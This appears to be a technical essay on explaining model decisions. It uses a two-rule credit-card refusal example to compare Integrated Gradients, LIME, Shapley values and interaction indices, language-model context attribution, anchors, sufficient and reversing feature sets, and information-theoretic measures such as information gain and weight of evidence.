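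Scores from Integrated Gradients also add up to the difference between the output and the reference output, and two networks that compute the same function always get the same scores. Its inventors argued that no other method of its type treats interchangeable features equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later papers contain counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give four other sets of axioms that single out the method within a class of attribution methods.

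Getting the sum within 5% of the right total usually takes only 20 to 300 gradient calculations, however many features there are, although a translation network needed up to 1,000. The user must choose a reference and have access to the model's gradients, and those gradients must be informative. A decision tree's gradients are not, because its output is flat except at sudden jumps.

Both card rules have the same problem, since somebody must decide what each rule would return for fractions before applying the method. If m and n stand for the missed payment and the missing account, m × n reproduces Rule 1 and m + n − mn reproduces Rule 2. With the fixed reference, the method gives each fact 0.5 under both formulas. But m² × n also reproduces Rule 1 for every possible applicant, and under it the missed payment gets two thirds and the missing account one third. The scores therefore depend partly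 on what the model would return for intermediate values, which no applicant can have. Such values make more sense for a pixel's brightness, which may be one reason the method suits images better than credit files.

Even when the intermediate values make sense, Integrated Gradients can give a different result from the Shapley value for the same reference. Suppose a model returns the smaller of two inputs, the reference is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one along the line from the reference to the input. Shapley values give each input half, because raising either one alone leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two answers "somewhat subjective".

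### Why the card scores differ

| Method | Rule 1, missed payment | Rule 1, no account | Rule 2, missed payment | Rule 2, no account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, population samples, equal weights | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| LIME, at most one difference | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley, fixed reference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley, population reference | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

LIME and Shapley values disagree most strikingly under Rule 2. Both use the whole population there, but LIME puts the missing account far ahead, while Shapley values produce a tie.

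A LIME coefficient is a slope that measures how much the refusal rate differs between applicants with and without a fact, regardless of how common the fact is. A Shapley value also takes into account how far the applicant is from the average. Lundberg and Lee show that, for a linear model with independent features, it equals the slope multiplied by that distance. Under Rule 2, the missed payment has a slope of 0.2 and a distance of 0.9, since only 10% of applicants share it. The missing account has a slope of 0.9 and a distance of 0.2, since 80% share it. Both products are 0.18, because the missing account influences refusals more but differs less from the average.

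But the two products add up to 0.36, and the gap to explain under Rule 2 is only 0.18. Shapley values remove the excess by taking 0.09 from each fact. Under Rule 1, the products are 0.72 and 0.02, which add up to 0.18 less than the gap, so each fact gains 0.09. LIME makes no such correction. Its fitted model predicts 0.82 for the applicant under Rule 1 and 1.18 under Rule 2, although the output is 1 in both cases. A refusal probability of 1.18 is impossible, and it arises because a linear model cannot represent two facts that overlap.

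### Interactions

The leftover 0.18 is an interaction, a joint effect of the two facts. Methods that give each feature a single number cannot show it separately. LIME leaves it out, and Shapley values divide it between the facts. With the fixed reference, each fact scores 0.5 whether the lender requires both for a refusal or only one, so the scores don't distinguish the two rules. The same problem arises in reviews, where "not" and "good" together mean something that neither word contributes alone. The inventors of these methods have acknowledged the problem. Lundberg and colleagues write that attributions must divide the effect of an interaction among the features, and Sundararajan and colleagues list interactions among the questions they had not addressed.

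The standard reply is to score groups of features as well as single ones. For a pair i and j, when the features in T are already known, the interaction is

Δ = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

This is the joint gain from adding both features, minus the gain from adding each alone. The Shapley interaction index is a weighted average of Δ over all possible sets T. The card example has only one T, the empty set. Lundberg and colleagues subtract half of the index from each feature's Shapley value and call the remainder that feature's main effect.

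| | Missed payment, main effect | No account, main effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1, fixed reference | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rule 2, fixed reference | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Rule 1, population | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Rule 2, population | 0.18 | 0.18 | −0.18 |

The index does distinguish the rules. A positive interaction means the facts need each other, and a negative one means they duplicate each other. The top two rows fully describe the logic of the two rules, which no pair of single scores could do.

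The drawback is the number of scores. A model with 100 features has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and the definition extends to groups of any size. Different indices also weight the sets T differently, so the user has to choose an index. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, reduce the computation by running the model on a sample of subsets, fitting an ensemble of trees to the results and calculating the trees' interactions exactly. On 54 datasets, their method came closer to the true values than the main alternatives. Correcting for the difference between the trees and the model helped mainly with fewer than 30 features or very large samples.

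Computing interactions is therefore becoming practical, but it makes explanations longer. With 100 features, scoring every pair adds 4,950 scores to a list of 100 that may already be too long to read out.

### Long inputs to language models

Language models make both difficulties worse, because a prompt may contain thousands of words whose meaning depends on how they combine. Researchers who study *context attribution* hold the model's response fixed and ask which parts of the supplied text produced it. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) defines the task as scoring each unit of context, such as a retrieved document, by its contribution to the response.

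The simplest score, leave-one-out, is how much less likely the response becomes when one unit is removed. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few model calls are needed to approximate all of these scores together. In the card example, leave-one-out gives the same results as LIME with nearby samples: 1 and 1 under Rule 1, 0 and 0 under Rule 2. If two retrieved documents contain the same fact, removing either one may change nothing, so both would score about zero. *TokenShapley* (2025) instead calculates Shapley values for individual tokens (words or pieces of words). These values can give credit to duplicated evidence, but calculating them involves many more combinations.

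*ContextCite* (2024) fits a sparse linear model to the effects of removing random sets of sources. It needs relatively few removals because usually only a few sources matter for any one statement. *TracLLM* (2025) describes ContextCite as LIME with every sample weighted equally, and found that neither method performed best on long contexts.

In *Focus-LIME*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain that LIME struggles with long documents because 1,000 altered copies of a contract several thousand words long are too few to separate the important words from the noise. They first used a small model to narrow the document to its most relevant paragraphs and sentences, then ran the large model on copies that varied only the words in those passages. For yes-or-no questions about contracts put to GPT-4o, deleting the 100 highest-scoring words lowered the probability of the original answer by 0.753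 on average, compared with 0 for the 100 words that plain LIME ranked highest. However, the large model is never tested on changes to the text the small one discarded, so if the two models rely on different passages, the explanation will miss those the large model used.

None of these scores represents interactions between features. Until recently, methods that did could handle only about 20 features. *SPEX* (2025) raised the limit to about 1,000 by assuming that only a few interactions matter, but it needed tens of thousands of model calls. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, noticed that when a large group of words interacts strongly, smaller groups within it usually do too. Decision trees grown one question at a time are good at finding such patterns. Their method masks random selections of words and runs the language model on each masked text. It then trains an ensemble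 of trees to predict the outputs and extracts the strongest interactions from the trees.

They tested it on film reviews and reading-comprehension passages of 256 to 512 words, on questions about sets of 64 to 128 sentences, and on captioned images. For each input, they took 1,000 new masked versions and measured how well the explanation predicted the model's output on them. Averaged over the datasets, the method was roughly 15% to 25% more faithful by this measure than a Lasso model with one score per feature, and it needed about a tenth as many model calls as SPEX. With more samples, the interaction model kept improving but the linear model stopped, which suggests that the linear model was limited by its form rather than by a shortage of data.

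This is good evidence that single scores leave out something the models use, but the test measures predictions on texts with about half the words masked, which are unlike anything a user would write. The method also still takes a lot of computation. At the largest budget, a review of 512 words required nearly 37,000 model calls. The resulting explanation was compact by the standards of the field, since about 200 terms were enough to match the accuracy of the full set, but a reader who wants to know why the model classified the review as negative would still have to choose among them.

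## Feature sets that settle or reverse the decision

An explanation can also name a few features without scoring them. A *sufficient set* is a group of features that, while they keep their values, guarantee the same decision whatever the other features are. A *reversing set* is a group of features that would alter the decision if all of them changed, but not if only some did. Both describe the decision the applicant received, whereas most attributions describe the score behind it.

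### Anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who invented LIME, also developed a well-known method for finding sufficient sets, to correct a weakness in LIME. For the review "This movie is not bad", LIME may give "not" a positive weight, and a reader could wrongly expect the word to have a positive effect in "not good" as well. *Anchors* (2018) replaced the weights with an if-then rule called an anchor. The anchor for this review is the pair "not" and "bad". If both words are present, the classifier almost always predicts a favourable review.

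To make "almost always" exact, the method generates altered copies z of the input x and calculates two quantities for each candidate anchor A:

precision(A) = P( f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies A )

coverage(A) = P( z satisfies A )

Here f returns the decision. Precision must reach a threshold, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95. Since the method estimates precision from samples, it also requires high confidence that the true value reaches the threshold. It selects the qualifying anchor with the widest coverage, because it applies to the most other cases. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) gives an example in which four words in a restaurant review form an anchor for a positive prediction, with precision 0.97 and coverage 0.12.

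The number of possible anchors doubles with every added feature, so the method can't try them all. It starts with an empty anchor, which applies to every input, and adds one condition at a time. In each round it keeps the ten candidates with the highest estimated precision, and it uses most of its model runs on candidates that are hard to tell apart. It returns the qualifying anchor with the widest coverage among those it finds. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an earlier version of the idea, looked for the shortest precise rule, on the grounds that longer rules take more effort to read and cover fewer cases.

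Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on 26 students with some training in machine learning. The students saw explanations of a model's decisions, then predicted its decisions on new cases or answered "I don't know". After one explanation of a model that predicts income, all the predictions students made with an anchor were right, compared with 68% with a LIME explanation. But students made predictions for only 43% of the cases with an anchor, compared with 89% with LIME. After a second explanation, 87% of predictions were right with anchors and 90% with LIME. Students did better with anchors on both sets of questions about photographs, and they also answered faster with them. The main benefit of anchors seems to be that people can see when one doesn't apply.

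Anchors work badly for borderline cases. The income model gave one man a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, and his anchor needed nine of twelve possible conditions, including his race, sex, age group and country. A reader learns little from such a rule except that the man was close to the threshold.

Precision is also an average over all the cases an anchor covers, so the decision may be much less stable for some of them. *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules* (2021) proposes rules that must reach the threshold in every case they cover. It also argues that the search in Anchors may return rules with unnecessary conditions.

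### The card's anchors

For the declined applicant, an anchor's precision is the refusal rate among applicants who share the anchor's facts, which is the population value of v.

| Facts in the anchor | Coverage | Precision, Rule 1 | Precision, Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| Missed payment | 10% | 0.8 | 1 |
| No account | 80% | 0.1 | 1 |
| Both | 8% | 1 | 1 |

At a threshold of 0.95, the only anchor under Rule 1 is both facts together. Under Rule 2, either fact is enough, and Anchors returns the missing account because it covers 80% of applicants, while the missed payment covers only 10%. The two facts had equal Shapley values here.

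The threshold matters as much as the rule. If we lowered the threshold to 0.75, the missed payment alone would qualify under Rule 1. The empty anchor would qualify under Rule 2 because the lender refuses 82% of applicants, so the applicant would receive an explanation with no reasons in it.

### Exact sufficient sets and reversing sets

Researchers in formal verification, which proves properties of programs mathematically, want a guarantee without exceptions. Their *abductive explanation* is a set of features whose values guarantee the decision whatever values the other features take, with no feature that could be dropped without losing that guarantee. To test a set, a solver searches for an input that keeps those values but receives a different decision. If it proves that no such input exists, the set is sufficient. The proof covers every combination the model accepts, including records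 that could never occur, so the set may include features that no real case would need. The card example has no such impossible records, and its abductive explanations are the smallest anchors at the 0.95 threshold.

Reversing sets come from the study of *counterfactual explanations*, which describe how the input would have had to differ for the outcome to differ. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, build on a method that David Martens and Provost designed for classifying documents, where an explanation was a smallest group of words whose removal changed the class. To cover other data, they replace each feature in the set with a chosen value, such as the population average. A set E explains the decision d(x) if

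d(x with E replaced) ≠ d(x), and d(x with E′ replaced) = d(x) for every smaller part E′ of E

Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed a different version in 2017, which looks for the smallest change in the feature values that would reverse the decision. It suits a borrower who wants to know how large a loan the lender would have approved.

For the card, the replacement values are a clean payment record and an existing account. Under Rule 1, each fact is a reversing set on its own, because replacing either one gets the applicant accepted. Under Rule 2, the decision reverses only if both are replaced.

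| | Smallest sufficient sets | Reversing sets |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | {missed payment, no account} | {missed payment}, {no account} |
| Rule 2 | {missed payment}, {no account} | {missed payment, no account} |

If the facts in a sufficient set hold, the lender will refuse her. A reversing set is necessary for the refusal, in the sense that the lender would have accepted her without those facts. Each fact is necessary but not sufficient under Rule 1, and sufficient but not necessary under Rule 2.

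The two columns mirror each other because every exact sufficient set must share a feature with every reversing set. If they had no feature in common, we could change the reversing set while holding the sufficient set fixed, and the decision would have to both change and stay the same. If the replacement values can be anything, the collection of sufficient sets determines the collection of reversing sets, and vice versa. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) uses this result to show that a feature missing from every minimal sufficient set is also missing from every reversing set.

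### High scores for features that change nothing

Fernández-Loría and colleagues argue that scores can misrepresent a decision even when they describe the prediction correctly. In one of their examples, a system uses three yes-or-no features and acts when the following score is at least 1:

A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃

When all three features are present, the score is 22. A₃ has the highest Shapley value, 10, and the other two have 6 each. The decision is nevertheless the same with or without A₃, because A₃ adds to the score only if A₁ or A₂ is present, and either of those already brings the score to 1.

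Calculating Shapley values for the decision fixes this example, correctly giving A₃ a score of zero. The method fails in another of their examples, where A₃ still scores zero even though replacing it alone reverses the decision. Revealing A₃ switches the decision on in some orders and off in others, and these effects cancel out in the average.

They found similar problems with real loans. They trained a model on data from Lending Club and simulated a lender that refused anyone with a predicted default risk above 23%. For one refused applicant, they allowed only the loan amount and income to change. Replacing either with its average would have reversed the refusal, and each had a Shapley value of 0.5. They then lowered the permitted risk by 2.5 percentage points. Reversing the refusal now required changing both features, which moved the applicant from the equivalent of Rule 1 to the equivalent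 of Rule 2, but each Shapley value stayed at 0.5.

In a series of reports, Huang and Marques-Silva argue more broadly that Shapley values can conflict with a feature's relevance to a decision. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) defines a feature as relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) lists ways the conflict can occur: an irrelevant feature can have a nonzero Shapley value, a relevant one can have a value of zero, and an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one.

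A small change to the card example produces the first of these conflicts. Suppose the lender refuses anyone who missed a payment and, because the card is for new customers only, anyone who already has an account. Our applicant's missed payment guarantees her refusal, and her lack of an account is irrelevant by the formal definition. With the population as reference, the missed payment scores 0.81, but the lack of an account scores −0.09 instead of zero.

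A defender of Shapley values can reply that −0.09 correctly answers a different question. Under this policy the lender refuses 28% of all applicants but only 10% of those without an account, so lacking one counts in an applicant's favour until we learn about the missed payment. Shapley's axioms guarantee a value of zero only for a feature that never changes v, and this one does. Fernández-Loría and colleagues similarly concede that their examples don't count against methods like SHAP, which were not designed to explain decisions.

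*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) rejects this kind of defence. It blames the averaging, because Shapley's formula counts groups of features that should have no say in the explanation, and it concludes that every tool built on these values is "fundamentally flawed". *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers three further objections:

- To the charge that its definition of relevance is arbitrary, it replies that research on logical abduction has used the same definition since the 1990s.
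- To the suggestion that a fixed reference would help, it replies that its first experiments found fixed references even more problematic.
- To the complaint that the counterexamples are tiny, it adds misleading scores from publicly available classifiers, while noting that nobody can realistically compute exact Shapley values for the complex models used in practice.

The counterexamples show that a high Shapley value does not prove that the decision depended on a feature. The verdict on every tool is broader than they justify, because it rests on the assumption that explaining a decision is the only reason to compute the scores. Someone studying how the predicted risk varies across applicants can use the score of −0.09, even though it would distract an applicant asking why the lender refused her.

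### Halpern and Pearl's definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of explanation that requires both sufficiency and a form of necessity. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, apply Halpern's 2016 version to models that label pictures. It is relative to K, a set of situations under consideration. A group of facts explains an outcome if:

1. setting those facts produces the outcome in every situation in K;
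2. in every situation in K where the facts and the outcome hold, at least one of the facts belongs to an *actual cause* of the outcome;
3. no smaller part of the group meets the first two conditions;
4. the facts and the outcome occur together in at least one situation in K.

An actual cause is a minimal set of facts whose change would have undone the outcome, if necessary with other facts held fixed. When the features don't influence one another, an actual cause is the same as a reversing set whose new values can be chosen freely.

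If K contains all four kinds of card applicant, the explanation under Rule 1 is both facts together. Under Rule 2 each fact alone is an explanation because it belongs to a pair whose replacement would have got the applicant accepted, even though replacing that fact alone would not have. Chockler and Halpern make the same point with an election in which three people can vote for a candidate and one vote is enough to win. Each vote cast explains the victory. They criticise an earlier adaptation by Ramaravind Mothilal and colleagues, which required the explanation itself to contain a whole actual cause. Under that requirement, the only explanation of the victory would be that all three people voted for the candidate, and the only explanation of the refusal under Rule 2 would be both facts.

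Chockler and Halpern prove that when features are independent and some combination of them would change the outcome, a smallest sufficient set automatically meets the necessity condition, so the condition adds nothing to an exact sufficient set. K is the more useful addition for a case like the card. If the applicant takes it for granted that she has no account and considers only people in the same position, the missed payment alone explains the refusal under Rule 1. K therefore works much like the reference in an attribution.

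The definition also has a version for explanations that hold only with high probability. For each explanation, α is how often the necessity condition holds and β is how often the sufficiency condition holds. With all applicants in K, the missed payment under Rule 1 has α = 1 and β = 0.8, while the missing account has α = 1 and β = 0.1. In this example, β equals an anchor's precision.

An explanation can have high values of both α and β and still be uninformative when the outcome is very common. A brain tumour classifier will report "no tumour" for nearly every scan from a typical population, so a single pixel might score well on both as an explanation. Chockler and Halpern recommend calculating the probabilities from patients whose doctors suspect a tumour, and requiring values very close to 1. The explanation would then have to include pixels from all the likely tumour sites.

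### Features that affect one another

Few real features are as independent as the two facts about the card applicant. *Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) uses an imaginary bank to show what goes wrong when someone acts on an explanation that ignores the connections between features. The bank approves a loan if income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000. Savings equal an initial deposit plus 30% of income, and people with savings above a million take out a safety deposit box. Everyone with a box therefore gets a loan, which makes the box a perfect anchor. But renting a box would not help a poor applicant get a loan, because it changes neither income nor savings.

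Beckers therefore distinguishes degrees of sufficiency. Savings of 45,001 are *directly sufficient*, since they guarantee approval whatever happens to the other features. An income of 50,000 with a deposit of 25,000 is only *weakly sufficient*, because it leads to savings of 40,000 and approval, but an applicant who heard this explanation might spend 20,000 of the savings and be refused. Beckers's solution, *strong sufficiency*, also lists the features that nobody may interfere with, here the savings.

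Working out what would reverse a decision also requires accounting for how changing one feature affects others. Suppose an applicant with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000 is rejected. If only income changed, it would have to rise to just over 100,000 for approval. But a higher income also increases savings, so just over 85,000 would be enough, provided the applicant doesn't spend the extra savings. Fernández-Loría and colleagues cite a similar case from earlier work, in which a mortgage applicant changes jobs to raise her income, then fails to qualify because she has been in the new job too briefly.

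Beckers also uses actual causes to find useful explanations when no single change would reverse the decision. In one example, an applicant earns 250,000 and has savings of 125,000, and either amount guarantees approval. Income is still an actual cause of the approval when compared with an income of 200,000, because 200,000 would not be enough by itself. This explanation is useful to someone who plans to change jobs and spend their savings.

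These distinctions matter for advice about acting in the world. Beckers proves that they disappear when no feature influences another, and he considers attribution appropriate when the question is only why the model produced its output. His definitions are hard to apply in practice because they require a causal model of the applicant's circumstances. He assumes this model is known perfectly, but a lender rarely has one at all.

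### Choosing among many sets

A decision often has several sufficient or reversing sets, and their definitions don't determine which to report. In Chockler and Halpern's example, a classifier may need only a cat's ears and nose to label the picture "cat", or only the tail and hind paws, or only the front paws and fur. Fernández-Loría and colleagues listed 15 reversing sets for one refused loan and six for another. The two loans had the same highest-scoring features but shared only one reversing set, the size of the loan.

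Preferring the shortest set may still leave several explanations to choose from. In another of their studies, a simulated advertiser used the pages people had "liked" on Facebook to target users over 50, and wrongly targeted a 34-year-old. Removing any one of at least five pages, including those for Paul McCartney, Elvis Presley and Leonard Cohen, would have reversed the decision, so at least five explanations were equally short.

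Fernández-Loría and colleagues respond by letting the user assign a cost to each feature. Their search then prioritises sets that reduce the score most per unit of cost. If a system warns a man about his risk of a heart attack, an infinite cost on changing his sex keeps that feature out of the explanation and leaves habits he can change. For the Facebook data, they gave obscure pages a higher cost because readers might not recognise them. One user's explanation changed from two little-known pages to four popular ones, including Pink Floyd and *American Idol*, which made it longer but probably easier to understand.

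The replacement values also affect which sets of features can explain a decision. When Fernández-Loría and colleagues replaced features with the population average, one borrower's loan was $16,122 above average, and its size alone explained the refusal. When they instead used values predicted from approved applicants with similar characteristics, the loan was only $123 larger than predicted, and the sole explanation was an income $32,568 lower than predicted.

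For the card, Rule 1 leaves two reversing sets of one fact each. If the aim is to name the fact that is easiest to change, the explanation should name the missing account, because the applicant can open an account but can't undo a missed payment. If the aim is to name what sets her apart from other applicants, it should name the missed payment, which only 10% of them share. Under Rule 2, coverage favours the missing account because it is common, so a preference for unusual facts would reverse the choice Anchors makes.

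## Measuring how much a feature tells about the decision

Under Rule 1, learning that an applicant missed a payment raises the chance of refusal from 8% to 80%, while learning that she has no account raises it only to 10%. We can use information theory to measure these changes in expectation, and explain the decision by naming the features that produce the largest ones.

### Entropy and information gain

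Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. For an outcome Y with possible values y, it is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. The decision has an entropy of 0.402 bits under Rule 1 and 0.680 bits under Rule 2. It is higher under Rule 2 because the refusal rate there, 82%, is closer to 50%.

Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after we learn the value of a feature X. Information gain is the fall from one to the other:

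H(Y | X) = Σ p(x) H(Y | X = x)

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Under Rule 1, an applicant who missed a payment has an 80% chance of refusal, which leaves 0.722 bits of uncertainty. An applicant who paid on time is always accepted, which leaves none. Since 10% of applicants missed a payment, the average uncertainty left is 0.072 bits. The uncertainty before knowing the payment history was 0.402 bits, so the information gain is 0.402 − 0.072 = 0.330 bits.

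| | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the decision | 0.402 | 0.680 |
| Information gain, missed payment | 0.330 | 0.030 |
| Information gain, no account | 0.027 | 0.586 |

Statisticians usually call the same quantity mutual information. *A Review of Feature Selection Methods Based on Mutual Information* (Vergara and Estévez, 2015) gives two reasons for its popularity. It detects any kind of relationship, including curved ones that a correlation coefficient would miss, and its value stays the same when a feature is rescaled in a reversible way.

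Information gain is best known for its use in growing decision trees. ID3, an algorithm that Ross Quinlan published in 1986, splits the training cases on the feature with the largest information gain, then repeats this within each branch. For the card, it would split first on the missed payment under Rule 1 and on the account under Rule 2. Under both rules, this first split settles the decision for most applicants. Under Rule 2, splitting on the account settles it for the 80% of applicants who have none, whereas splitting on the missed payment would settle it for only 10%.

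### From the population to one applicant

Information gain describes a feature across all applicants. For one applicant we can use pointwise information, which compares the probability of the decision actually made before and after we learn one of her facts:

i(x; y) = log₂ [ p(y | x) / p(y) ]

Under Rule 1, the missed payment raises the probability of refusal tenfold, from 0.08 to 0.8, which gives log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits of information. The missing account raises it from 0.08 to 0.1, which gives 0.32 bits. Under Rule 2, either fact raises the probability from 0.82 to 1, which gives 0.29 bits.

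Information gain is the average of pointwise information over all applicants and their decisions. Under Rule 2, the two facts have the same pointwise information for this applicant, but the account has almost twenty times the information gain of the missed payment because of applicants who don't resemble her.

| What we learn under Rule 2 | Share of applicants | Chance of refusal | Uncertainty left (bits) |
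|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment | 10% | 1 | 0 |
| Paid on time | 90% | 0.8 | 0.722 |
| Has no account | 80% | 1 | 0 |
| Has an account | 20% | 0.1 | 0.469 |

Information gain scores a question, such as whether the applicant has an account, by averaging over every answer the lender might receive, while pointwise information scores only the answer this applicant gave. Both facts about our applicant remove all the uncertainty about the decision. For most people, though, learning that they paid on time leaves the decision nearly as uncertain as before, while learning that they have no account shows that they will be refused.

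Information gain gives each feature a single number for all applicants, so its ranking is the same for everyone. Two percent of applicants missed a payment but have an account. Under Rule 2, the lender refuses them only because of the missed payment, but information gain still ranks the account first. For these applicants, pointwise information gives the missed payment 0.29 bits and the account −3.04 bits. The account's value is negative because having an account makes refusal much less likely.

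Someone designing the application form could sensibly use information gain to decide what to ask first, but it is the wrong measure for a refused applicant, however accurately it is estimated.

### Removing one fact from a complete record

Pointwise information starts with nothing known and adds one fact. Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko proposed the reverse in 2008. Their *information difference* starts with the applicant's complete record x and removes feature i:

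log₂ p(y | x) − log₂ p(y | x without feature i)

They calculated the second probability by running the model with each value the missing feature could take and averaging the predictions, weighted by how common each value is.

Under Rule 1, the information difference is again 3.32 bits for the missed payment and 0.32 for the missing account. A refusal needs both facts, so its probability is the product of their frequencies. Learning one fact therefore raises that probability by the same factor whether or not we already know the other. Under Rule 2, both facts score zero because either one guarantees the refusal, even if we forget the other.

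Leave-one-out scoring fails in the same way, and averaging over orders corrects both. Whichever fact comes first gives 0.29 bits and the other adds nothing, so each gets an average of 0.14 bits. Kononenko's group soon adopted this kind of averaging, and *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) uses sampling to limit the number of calculations.

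### Weight of evidence

The statistician I. J. Good popularised a measure that uses odds instead of probabilities. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The weight of evidence that a fact e provides for a hypothesis h is

woe(h : e) = log [ odds(h | e) / odds(h) ] = log [ p(e | h) / p(e | not h) ]

The two forms are equal by Bayes' rule. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates them with a doctor who wonders whether a feverish patient has the flu. If the fever doubles the odds of flu, its weight is log 2. Equivalently, people with the flu are twice as likely to have a fever as people without the flu.

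In natural logarithms, which credit analysts use, the missed payment has a weight of 3.83 in favour of refusal under Rule 1, and the missing account has a weight of 0.25. Adding a feature's weight to the log odds of refusal before the evidence gives the log odds after it. A refusal rate of 8% has log odds of −2.44, and adding 3.83 gives 1.39, which corresponds to an 80% chance of refusal.

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues find this separation useful because people, including experts, often neglect how common an outcome is. An explanation can show the starting odds on one line and each fact's weight below it. They also adapt the measure to problems with many possible outcomes. For a diagnosis, their method might first give the evidence for viral diseases over bacterial ones, then the evidence for one virus over the others. In an earlier version, *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented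 Explanations* (Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019), they suggested showing only facts with a weight beyond about ±2, a rule of thumb from Good. By that standard, an explanation under Rule 1 would name only the missed payment.

Weight of evidence has no finite value when a fact makes the outcome certain, because the odds are then infinite. Under Rule 2, either fact makes the outcome certain. The measure is therefore better suited to an uncertain outcome, such as default, than to a decision that follows a fixed rule.

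### Evidence given the rest of the record

Lenders have long used weight of evidence in scorecards, where every category of a characteristic gets one value for the whole population. Sudjianto and Burakov object that using 85% of a credit limit then has the same weight in a fifteen-year file with no late payments as in a two-year file with several. Their conditional version measures what a characteristic adds once everything else in the applicant's record is known:

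Wⱼ(x) = log odds(default | x) − log odds(default | x without j)

Suppose 10% of applicants who share this applicant's other characteristics default, and 20% of those who also share her card borrowing do. The odds of default are then 2.25 times as high (1:4 instead of 1:9), so her card borrowing provides log 2.25 = 0.81 units of evidence. We can't use this number to predict what would happen if she paid off the balance.

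In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulated credit files, conditioning made a large difference. Using less than 20% of a credit limit had an ordinary weight of −1.71, which is strongly favourable. Its true conditional weight averaged only −0.49 in established files and −0.12 in young ones. Low card use suggests that a person is not under financial stress, but the payment history and recent credit applications may already have shown that.

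The conditional weights don't generally add up to the total evidence in the record. If a file lists the same late payment under two headings, removing either entry loses no evidence, so both get a weight of zero even though the late payment is informative. The sum is too large when two characteristics are informative only as a pair. For example, if default risk depends on whether two independent coin tosses differ, removing either toss loses all the evidence. Each toss therefore gets a weight equal to the total evidence, and the sum is twice the total.

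Across five runs of the simulation, the conditional weights summed to noticeably less than the total evidence for 75% to 81% of refused applicants and noticeably more for 15% to 21%. The total evidence averaged between 1.39 and 1.58, while the weights summed to between 0.74 and 0.88.

If we average each characteristic's contribution over all the orders in which the characteristics could be revealed, the contributions add up to the total change in the log odds of default. These averages are Shapley values. They divide the evidence equally between the duplicate entries, and also between the two coin tosses.

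They can still differ from the Shapley values of a model's own log-odds score, even when the model is perfect, because averaging log odds gives a different result from averaging probabilities and then converting to log odds. Suppose the unknown characteristics make log odds of 0 and 4 equally likely. The average of the log odds is 2, but the average of the two probabilities converts to log odds of 1.05. The evidence available to someone who doesn't know those characteristics is 1.05.

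Sudjianto and Burakov don't offer these weights as the legal reason for a refusal. For the applicant whose leading reason changed with the comparison group, the true conditional weights were 2.01 for delinquency and 1.05 for revolving credit. Those weights describe her risk of default, but the lender has to explain the gap between her score and a passing one.

### Redundancy and synergy

*Redundancy* is information that features share, and *synergy* is information available only from a combination of features. Vergara and Estévez show both with four yes-or-no features. The outcome is "yes" if x₁ is true or if exactly one of x₂ and x₃ is true, and x₄ is a copy of x₁. Alone, x₂ and x₃ each have an information gain of zero, but together they have 0.311 bits. The identical features x₁ and x₄ each have 0.311 bits, and together they still have only 0.311. A procedure that scored features one at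 a time would discard x₂ and x₃ and keep both x₁ and its copy.

A simple test subtracts the separate gains from the joint gain:

I({A, B}; Y) − I(A; Y) − I(B; Y)

The result is +0.311 for x₂ and x₃ and −0.311 for the copies. For the card, it is 0.045 bits under Rule 1 and 0.063 bits under Rule 2. It cannot be negative for independent features, and the two facts about the card applicant are independent. The Shapley interaction index was negative under Rule 2 because either fact can replace the other, so "redundant" means something different in each calculation.

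A single number can also hide redundancy and synergy that occur together. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) showed that this test gives only the difference between the two, and proposed measuring them separately. For each possible outcome, Williams and Beer take the smallest amount of information that any one feature provides about it, then average these amounts to get the redundancy. By their definition, the card facts under Rule 2 have about 0.03 bits of redundancy and 0.09 bits of synergy, while the simple test gives only the difference of 0.06 bits.

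### Informative features the model ignores

All of these measures depend on how often things occur together, so a feature can score highly without playing any part in the decision. For example, neither card rule uses distance from a branch. Suppose 90% of the applicants without an account live far away, 10% of those with one do, and distance is unrelated to missed payments. The information gain of distance under Rule 2 is then 0.309 bits, ten times that of the missed payment, which the rule does use. If our applicant lives far from a branch, that fact has 0.25 bits of pointwise information about her refusal, almost as much as the 0.29 bits for each real reason.

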